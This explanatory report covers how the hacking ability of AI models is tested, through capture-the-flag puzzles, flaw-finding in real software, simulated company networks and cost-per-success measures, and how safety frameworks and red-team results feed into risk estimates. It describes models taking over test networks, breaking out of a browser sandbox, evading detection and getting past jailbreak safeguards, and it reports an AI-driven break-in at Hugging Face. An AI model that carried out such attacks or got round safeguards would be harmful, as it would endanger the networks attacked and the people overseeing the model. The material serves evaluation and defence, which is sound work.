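Cyber tests come closer to measuring real attack success than tests of fraud or biological weapons do, because both the attack and its target are software. A tester can build an imitation company network, let an AI model attack it and have a computer check whether the model reached its goal. The test needs no laboratory or volunteers to play victims. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, adds that network attacks require no physical logistics, so a model could carry one out from start to finish.

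Evaluators cannot legally attack a company without its permission, so they rely on substitutes that range from small puzzles to real software products and simulated networks.

### Puzzles with a hidden flag

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a short piece of text, called the flag, that the model can get by exploiting a security flaw. The model solves the challenge if it produces this text. This leaves much less room for grading mistakes than asking another AI model whether a chatbot's answer looks harmful.

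Scores on such narrow tasks have risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about 50% by late 2025. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

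An attack on a company usually takes many steps, so even a low failure rate at each step can stop most attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one chance at each. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps will complete only about 19% of attacks, while one that succeeds at 99% will complete about 72%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the effect is usually smaller, but a high score on separate puzzles doesn't guarantee that a model can finish a long attack.

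Fixed sets of challenges also become less useful over time. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, evaluators can no longer use the original test to distinguish between the strongest models.

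### Flaws in real software

A puzzle has a solution because somebody put one there. Irregular's FrontierCyber test offers no such assurance. It gives the model a goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw. To succeed, the model may have to find a weakness that nobody knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges:

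| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The newer model solved two and a half times as many challenges. The difficulty labels are less reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard than on medium. Irregular does not report the number of attempts or the budget for each challenge with these results, so it is unclear how much effort each success took.

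Some of the successes would matter outside the test. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Irregular is disclosing this and the other new flaws to the organisations responsible.

In another successful test, GPT-6 Astra took control of part of a common web browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a layer that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second flaw to get through the sandbox in an ordinary browser. The model therefore met the test's goal but did not complete an end-to-end attack on the browser as people use it.

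### Attacking a whole network

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to plan an attack, complete a chain of steps and recover when something fails. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, and Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Range | Model | Runs | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 6 |
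| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 2 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 10 | 1 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 3 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |

GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level puzzles, but Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times as often. Each model had ten runs, so chance could explain the difference, and the Mythos Preview figure comes from a later round of testing. Still, a buyer or regulator who looked only at the puzzle scores would have had no reason to expect Mythos Preview to do better on The Last Ones. The Mythos Preview results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the GPT-5.5 result comes from Digital Watch.

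NIST ran the test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. It reported full completions and also how far the model got. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and step 28.5 for the most capable US models.

When hardly any run succeeds, the average step count still distinguishes a model that nearly finishes from one that fails at the start. But models with the same average can pose very different risks. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps with one full completion, so its other nine runs stopped at about step 15 on average. A model that finished half its runs and got stuck at step 2 in the rest would have the same average but succeed five times as often.

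Irregular's own multi-stage test, CyScenarioBench, shows a similar rise between generations. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

### The Zero Energy result

AISI deliberately left a route for models to find in its earlier ranges, and it describes The Last Ones as "small" and "weakly defended". Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the purpose was to test whether a model could find an attack path by itself in a network whose design had been reviewed for security.

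The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it and took advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The models received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the part of the network used for research, and had to work out everything else without human help.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, after an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth.

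| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

These figures appear in Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. The model's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 warns against news coverage that compared those five hours with the five months AISI's staff spent building the test, because building a test is a different job from passing it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker (uplift), so the result covers only whether attacks succeed.

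Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model can usually do this, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22% at 95% confidence. The test conditions add more uncertainty than the number of runs does. A mistake in the network setup gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but AISI thinks they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The next version will have separate tests for an attacker outside the network and an attacker who already has a foothold.

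Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search through but also fewer possible ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve it.

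Irregular concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI then reported that the same model had taken over a network that Zorz calls hardened. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because evaluators have no common standard for how much security makes a target "hardened". To compare them, a reader needs to know which defences were in place.

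### Who was defending the network?

A company's network has two kinds of safeguards. Some block an attacker automatically, such as passwords and restrictions on which computers can connect to each other. Others depend on somebody noticing the attacker and responding, for example by disconnecting a computer or cancelling a stolen password. A cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks) that has only automatic safeguards does not test whether an AI can succeed when people are trying to detect and stop it.

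Zero Energy had automatic defences, including software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. But no person or AI checked the alerts or responded to them, so the models faced no penalty for being detected. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which might have given an attentive security team enough time to react, but the test cannot show whether the team would have seen anything worth reacting to.

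This gap is wider for The Last Ones, where AISI describes even the built-in defences as weak. The published scores for that range count steps and completions, so a noisy attack scores the same as a stealthy one that gets equally far. FrontierCyber tests models against individual products, so it also leaves out a company's security staff. None of these results shows that a model can get past people who are watching for an attack.

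Irregular tests some of the missing skill separately, with short challenges in evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well on these:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The whole set contains only 22 challenges, so the evasion figure is based on a handful of tasks. Still, evasion, the skill that matters most on a closely watched network, hardly improved between two models that scored very differently on Zero Energy and FrontierCyber. A large improvement in one part of an attack does not necessarily bring an equal improvement in the others.

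AISI also did the Zero Energy runs with OpenAI's protections against cyber misuse switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get from the models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The refusal rate and the Zero Energy result measure different things, and multiplying them would not give the chance of a successful attack, because a persistent attacker can try many prompts and a single failure to refuse may be enough to start.

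Attacks in a test can also spread to real networks. This happened in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as a complete cyberattack by an AI model. Zero Energy's models never had internet access.

### DeepMind's framework for the whole attack

Defenders cannot learn from a single success rate which part of an attack AI makes easier. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes a way to find out. It starts from a standard model that divides a cyberattack into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to carrying out the attacker's final aim.

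Their main concern is cost. Some phases have traditionally required so much time or expertise that only well-funded groups could manage them. If AI makes such a phase cheap, many more people can attempt the whole attack. The framework has four stages:

1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks, as economists use a basket of goods to track inflation. The researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types of attack, including phishing and malicious software.
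2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the phases that cost attackers the most. The researchers used records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate relative costs.
3. Build tests of whether AI makes those phases cheaper, for example by measuring time, success rate, the skill a person still needs and how easily the attack can be repeated on other targets.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model changes the cost of an attack.

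Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 100 hours, including 80 hours on one difficult phase and one hour on an easy phase. A model that halves the time needed for the difficult phase saves 40 hours, while one that gets a perfect score on the easy phase saves at most one hour.

To test the framework, Rodriguez and colleagues gave an early Gemini 2.0 Flash model 50 unpublished challenges, allowing 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 in the hardest group. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about staying hidden and 6.25% on tasks about exploiting flaws. The researchers judged that AI at the time mostly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also found that evaluators focused heavily on exploiting flaws and gave too little attention to other phases, such as evasion and keeping access to a network after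 breaking in.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since current models complete far harder ranges than this model could. The advice about neglected phases is still relevant, since Zero Energy has no security team. However, the framework covers the end-to-end attack by testing skills from different phases in separate challenges, and a model could pass each of them without being able to carry out a complete attack. The reported results are also mostly solve rates, which only indirectly show how much money or time an attacker would save.

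### Expected cost per success

Irregular proposes a more direct measure of cost:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

If a tester runs a model 100 times at an average of $5 per run and it succeeds four times, the expected cost per success is $500 ÷ 4 = $125. Plenty of criminals could afford that, so a 4% success rate doesn't mean the risk is low.

In one of Irregular's own challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so each success cost about $224. In another challenge, the model succeeded more often, in 4.16% of runs, but each run cost $40.18, so each success cost about $965, more than four times as much.

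The total cost has to include failed runs. In the second challenge, a successful run cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped when it reached the goal, whereas many failed runs continued until they hit the limit. Reporting only the $7.15 would make the attack look about 135 times cheaper than it was.

The expected cost of a successful attack is an average, so an attacker may have to spend more. If runs are independent, cost $1 each and succeed 1% of the time, the expected cost is $100, but an attacker who spends $100 has a 63% chance of succeeding. A 95% chance would take about $300.

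Whether cost is the right measure depends on the threat model. Here are two imaginary AI models attacking the same kind of network:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per run | 50% | 5% |
| Cost per run | $200 | $10 |
| Expected cost per success | $400 | $200 |
| Chance of success within three runs | 87.5% | 14% |

A criminal who attacks hundreds of companies and doesn't care which attacks succeed would prefer Model B, while a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry and expects to be locked out after a few failures would prefer Model A. Irregular acknowledges this limit and recommends its measure for attackers who can retry freely or choose among many targets, but not for cases where detection has serious consequences. Attackers on an undefended range can retry without penalty, so a cost measured there may be far too low for a network whose defenders learn from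 each failed attack.

Expected cost per success adds the most information when models have the same success rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time they finished, but the newer model's median cost was 61% lower. If a model never fails, its expected cost per success is its mean cost per run, which may differ from the median if a few runs were unusually expensive.

If no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since a task that a model fails after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2. Prices also change over time, and a skilled group may run a model more cheaply than the tester did, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well and repeating the tests regularly.

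### Attacks outside the laboratory

Reports from real networks can show whether attackers are using these abilities. On 3 November 2026, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting them.

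Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. This doesn't contradict the earlier statement, which was about newly discovered flaws, because the later one was about attacks on familiar flaws. According to the agency, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the tools don't give a typical attacker any ability that was previously out of reach. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

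This resembles DeepMind's 2025 conclusion about speed and scale. It also fits the broader view in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but will probably make them quicker and more efficient. For attacks of this kind, how much a successful attack costs matters more than whether a model can do something new.

The NCSC's account cannot confirm any laboratory success rate, because it is based partly on incidents that organisations reported, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted attacks failed or went unnoticed. A rise in reports could also reflect better detection or greater interest in AI, though these are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

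The NCSC also describes attackers who use cheap or illicitly resold models against organisations that have neglected basic security. The attacker in the Zero Energy test was instead an unreleased version of a leading model with its safeguards off. NIST's trial of Kimi K3 is closer to the threat the NCSC describes, although its score is much less striking. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts on a small, weakly defended network.

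## What do company frameworks and official guidance ask evaluators to show?

The leading companies use safety frameworks to decide whether a measured result, such as Kimi K3's one full completion in ten attempts, means a model is too dangerous to release. In these frameworks, each developer sets capability thresholds and describes the protections a model needs once it reaches them.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these company documents as a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company still bases its management of the most serious risks on its older safety framework. The evidence of danger a company accepts can therefore affect how it shows regulators that it complies.

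The three most relevant frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, but the company still used the 2025 thresholds when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in September.

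### What the thresholds measure

| Threshold | Wording of the test | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical or biological weapon | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Uplift | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Whether AI can replace top specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
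| OpenAI, biological and chemical (High) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Uplift | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyber (High) | "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Ability to complete an attack | No baseline |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | "uplift in reference scenarios" | Uplift and the harm expected from it | No generative AI |
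| Google, cyber | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Uplift and the harm expected from it | No generative AI |

A model can also meet OpenAI's High cyber threshold by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks by users.

A model doesn't reach any of these thresholds just by writing a plan that impresses an expert. But the companies rarely measure uplift directly, so they still rely on scores for output realism as evidence. OpenAI starts with automated tests of proxies and sets a score in advance that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outsiders. This second step can matter a lot, since good written answers did not clearly improve novices' laboratory work in the Active Site trial.

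In 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, because such tests could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, based on whatever evidence is available. This lets the company use new trials as soon as they appear, but outsiders can't tell beforehand which result would cross a threshold. Anthropic also accepts that developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment looks like.

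OpenAI's cyber thresholds are easier to check because they describe things a model does. At the higher level, Critical, a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Irregular had switched the sandbox off in its own browser test, so OpenAI's result is closer to a complete attack. But OpenAI's published examples of such assessments cover one browser and one operating system, and readers have to trust its judgement that this amounts to "many" systems.

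### Compared with what?

Whether a model is judged to provide meaningful uplift can depend on the baseline. Suppose novices complete some harmful task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% of the time with a free AI model from early 2026, and 25% of the time with a new model. The new model multiplies their success rate by five compared with OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, but by only 1.25 compared with the free model they could already use.

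A fixed baseline stops risk from building up unnoticed when each new model adds only a little. A current baseline is better for deciding whether withholding a particular model would prevent any harm. NIST's guidance on managing misuse risk takes what CSIS calls a "marginal-risk approach". In the CSIS version, evaluators ask how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has, so the answer changes as those tools improve.

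The companies also consider other available models when deciding whether to release their own, so a model can cross a capability threshold and still be released partly because others are no safer. When Google judges the remaining risk, it may consider that another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than that competitor. Anthropic must report its models' risk in absolute terms too. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

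### Results before and after developer safeguards

Evaluators can test a model with the developer's safeguards on to estimate what an attacker can get from the product as sold, or without them to estimate what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the model.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use evidence about risk both before and after safeguards. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, then writes a separate report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. Google distinguishes inherent risk, before safeguards, from residual risk. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the "remaining absolute risk" after its protections.

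GPT-6 Astra went through both stages. OpenAI rated its cyber capability as Critical, then concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. Some of the published capability scores reflect an intermediate level of access that OpenAI plans to give vetted defenders, who can use more of the model's cyber skills than ordinary customers can. Each result is valid only for the version and the kind of user tested.

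*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI, shows what readers would miss if they saw only a model's test score or only its compliance rate. It scored four models, all now outdated, on chemistry questions related to weapons, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
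|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The knowledge test could not distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, although one was much more likely to comply with a dangerous request. The compliance test could not distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 scored much higher on knowledge and would be the greater concern if its safeguards failed. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with harmless-looking questions that the models would answer. The knowledge scores in the first column are therefore a rough substitute for a real test of capability.

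### How does a red-team result become an estimate of risk?

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get past a model's safeguards. Knowing that they needed 50 hours is useful, but a company needs more information to decide whether to release the model.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises a way to connect the two, which AISI developed with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. It takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An imaginary developer goes through these steps:

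1. Test the safeguards separately, since testing them all at once is often impractical, and estimate how much effort each one costs an attacker.
2. Combine the estimates into an overall picture of how much the safeguards slow attackers down.
3. Enter that result into an "uplift model", together with findings from capability tests and threat modelling, to estimate how much misuse the safeguards prevent.
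4. Keep measuring after release, and strengthen the safeguards or change the terms of access if the estimated risk becomes too high.

Red-teaming supplies only part of what the third step needs. It can't measure how many people would attempt an attack in a year or how long they would keep trying. Nobody can count would-be attackers reliably, so these estimates depend heavily on judgement. Capability tests can help estimate how often attackers would succeed with the model's help, but the biology trials show how uncertain that estimate remains.

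A much simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much the result can depend on judgement. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some harmful project. Each has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with a model's full help. Red-teamers find that getting this help takes 50 hours of work. Anyone who gives up on getting it sooner continues the project without AI.

| Situation | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
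|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | – |
| AI without safeguards | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Safeguards, and 10% of attackers persist for 50 hours | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards, and 50% of attackers persist for 50 hours | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The last two rows have the same red-team result, but the added risk differs by a factor of five because they use different guesses about attackers' patience. The calculation still helps because the developer has to state that guess openly, so others can challenge it.

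The estimate also depends on the red team's skill. If real attackers are more skilled, they will need less than 50 hours. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many weaknesses in its chemical and biological safeguards as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September on its biological-weapons classifiers (filters meant to detect dangerous requests and answers). This is better evidence than a refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts, because the system and the bounty participants were both actively searching for weaknesses. But a state's specialists might still find weaknesses that both missed.

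### Does a compliant answer count as a successful attack?

The simplest refusal tests count every non-refusal as a success for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, so by this definition the other 8.5% succeeded. The 8.5% figure doesn't show how many of those answers would have helped anyone.

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer, which may be wrong, too general to act on, or beyond what the user can carry out. The AI Security Institute's fraud test scored generic answers only 2 out of 6, but a test that counted every answer as a success would have scored them the same as material ready for use in a crime.

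The usual remedy is to have a judge, often another AI model, score how harmful each answer is. StrongREJECT, an automated grader from 2024, was an early attempt at this. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes a failure in which an automated attack rewrote a request about deceiving a doctor into a vaguer and mostly harmless one. The model answered the new question, and StrongREJECT gave the answer a high harmfulness score because it had little ability to check whether the answer served the original purpose. Some attack methods make a refusal less likely but also restrict how the model may write, which can make the answer worse.

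Chouldechova and colleagues warned in 2026 that a judge's mistakes can also distort comparisons between models. This can happen even with a fairly good judge. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests. Model A gives 100 answers that would help an attacker, and Model B gives 20. The judge counts 95% of these useful answers as successes, but also 10% of all other responses.

| | Model A | Model B |
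|---|---|---|
| Truly useful answers | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Useful answers the judge counts | 95 | 19 |
| Other responses the judge counts | 90 | 98 |
| Measured success rate | 18.5% | 11.7% |

Model A is five times as helpful to attackers as Model B, but its measured rate is only about 1.6 times as high because most of Model B's apparent successes are mistakes by the judge. If the judge made more mistakes on Model B's responses than on Model A's, the ranking could reverse. Testers can reduce the problem by having specialists check a sample of the judge's decisions, then reporting how often it was wrong for each model.

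### Which documents ask for tests against outside defences?

OpenAI's cyber thresholds come closest, because they refer to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". To show that a model can carry out such attacks, an evaluator has to test it against a target with working defences. The thresholds don't specify which defences make a target hardened or whether people must be monitoring the network, so it is unclear whether a cyber range like Zero Energy, where nobody responded to alerts, would qualify.

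OpenAI's biological threshold contains no such condition. OpenAI tests whether a model can use online tools to order materials, but does not ask evaluators to find out whether a supplier's checks would stop the order. For protection against malicious users, it lists three kinds of claim a safeguards report might make, all about the developer's safeguards: that users can't get the model to help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

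Google defines its misuse thresholds by expected harm, which depends on how well potential victims can defend themselves. Taken literally, this definition requires evidence about downstream safeguards, but Google doesn't require any particular test of them. Instead, it makes assumptions about them when it recommends how securely developers should guard their models. For example, it expects automated cyber defence to limit the damage from a stolen model, and it considers some biological and chemical threats hard to defend against. Both assumptions are plausible, but Google gives no measurements for either. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of biological and chemical weapons that covers threat modelling, the model's capability levels and independent testing.

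Anthropic's risk reports must include any other factors relevant to the analysis, which can include outside defences, but Anthropic does not require tests against those defences. For novel weapons, it plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to them early. This work could strengthen outside defences without measuring how well they work. AISI's summary mentions better outside defences, such as hardened infrastructure, as an alternative way to argue that releasing a model is safe.

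The CSIS proposals are more explicit. Musheno wants evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor and the bottleneck the model removes, and to report "the human interventions and physical constraints that remain". Government bodies and independent experts would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model. The proposals don't explain how to combine these findings or how close the model would have to bring someone to causing harm before anyone acted.

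For biology, CSIS recommends preserving barriers such as the screening of customers and DNA orders. An evaluator could in principle score a model against that screening, but the US government's screening framework is out of date. A revision was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later.

Most fraud does too little harm to fall under these frameworks, even though tests against downstream safeguards are most advanced for fraud. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The €95 million theft from Fideuram was more than a thousand times smaller. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its criteria. Google has kept an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. That threshold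 at least concerns what people do rather than how convincing a message looks. Google describes research on this risk as "nascent" and warns that the threshold may change substantially.

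## When is attack success the wrong thing to score?

One failed step can stop a long attack, so an AI model can improve substantially while its success rate stays at zero. This is called a floor effect. An evaluator who counts only complete attacks may see no change until the model is already dangerous.

The table extends the earlier example of a 32-step attack, with equally hard steps and one try at each.

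| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the attack | Chance of at least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% | 99% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% gets more than twice as far into the attack on average, but ten runs would probably show no successful attacks before or after the improvement.

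On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, the number of steps completed also gave a warning that the success rate could not. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps but never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten.

The usual reply is to keep the full attack as the test but also score progress through it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends using milestones instead of a simple pass or fail where possible. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also favours checkpoints, and says evaluators should know how close a model is to a danger threshold before the model crosses it. The Last Ones can be scored this way because its 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

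Counting completed steps works well for cyberattacks, where a computer can record each step. But the count is only a proxy for success. If all steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 would finish about one run in five. Opus 4.6 never finished, perhaps because some later steps were much harder. Automatic checks can also miss progress. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of simulated networks, may undercount partial progress and valid but unexpected routes.

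The biology trial at Active Site shows both the value and the limits of partial scores. Although almost nobody finished the three central tasks, Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped people advance at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group was behind on only one of the 22 steps, but that step was the final completion of the DNA-assembly task. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier steps would have wrongly predicted that the AI group would finish that task more often.

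### The model or the defence?

A success rate measures an attack and a defence together. Suppose a tester tries two voice-cloning tools against two versions of a bank's spoof detector, with these invented results:

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Old cloning tool | 20% | 4% |
| New cloning tool | 40% | 12% |

If the tester tried the old tool before the bank's upgrade and the new tool after it, the measured success rate would fall from 20% to 12%. The bank is safer, but the new tool is more dangerous than the old one against either detector. Another bank that still uses the old detector now faces twice the success rate it did before.

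The attack success score also depends on the tester's choices. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists these choices as the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling.

The best-developed reply is to measure capability and safeguards separately, as AISI's example safety case does, so that a developer can see which has changed. However, AISI designed this method for developers' safeguards. Applying it to a bank would require figures the bank may not share. The bank's defences may also fail together, as a spoof detector and a matcher can.

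A simpler precaution is to record exactly what the tester used. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommends recording the exact version of the model, the judge, the instructions and the settings. It would make sense to record the exact version of the defence too. These records would not keep a result up to date, but readers could tell which part had become outdated.

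New models can make a result outdated even if the defence stays the same. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones six times in ten, up from three. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes AISI's test environment as saturated and the jump in performance as large enough to make forecasts uncertain. Proxies also become outdated, but evaluators can replace them more easily.

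### What does a failed attack prove?

If a test attack fails, the defence may be strong or the tester may be weak. Kaur, who works at the research laboratory of a security company, gives a formula for how much a failure should reassure anyone:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × [(1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>

Here q<sub>1</sub> is the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model is dangerous, q<sub>0</sub> is the chance if the model is acceptably safe, and n is the number of independent attempts, all of which fail. The next table applies the formula to some of Kaur's illustrative figures, for an evaluator who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptably safe.

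| Test | q<sub>1</sub> | q<sub>0</sub> | Attempts | Probability of danger after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 44% |
| Skilled attack that rarely works on safe models | 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Attack that works on nearly every model | 90% | 85% | 1 | 40% |

Passing the 520 prompts provides little reassurance because even the dangerous model would pass all of them about 59% of the time. One failure by the skilled attack is much stronger evidence of safety. But an attack's high success rate does not make it a good test, since the last attack would nearly always have succeeded against a safe model too.

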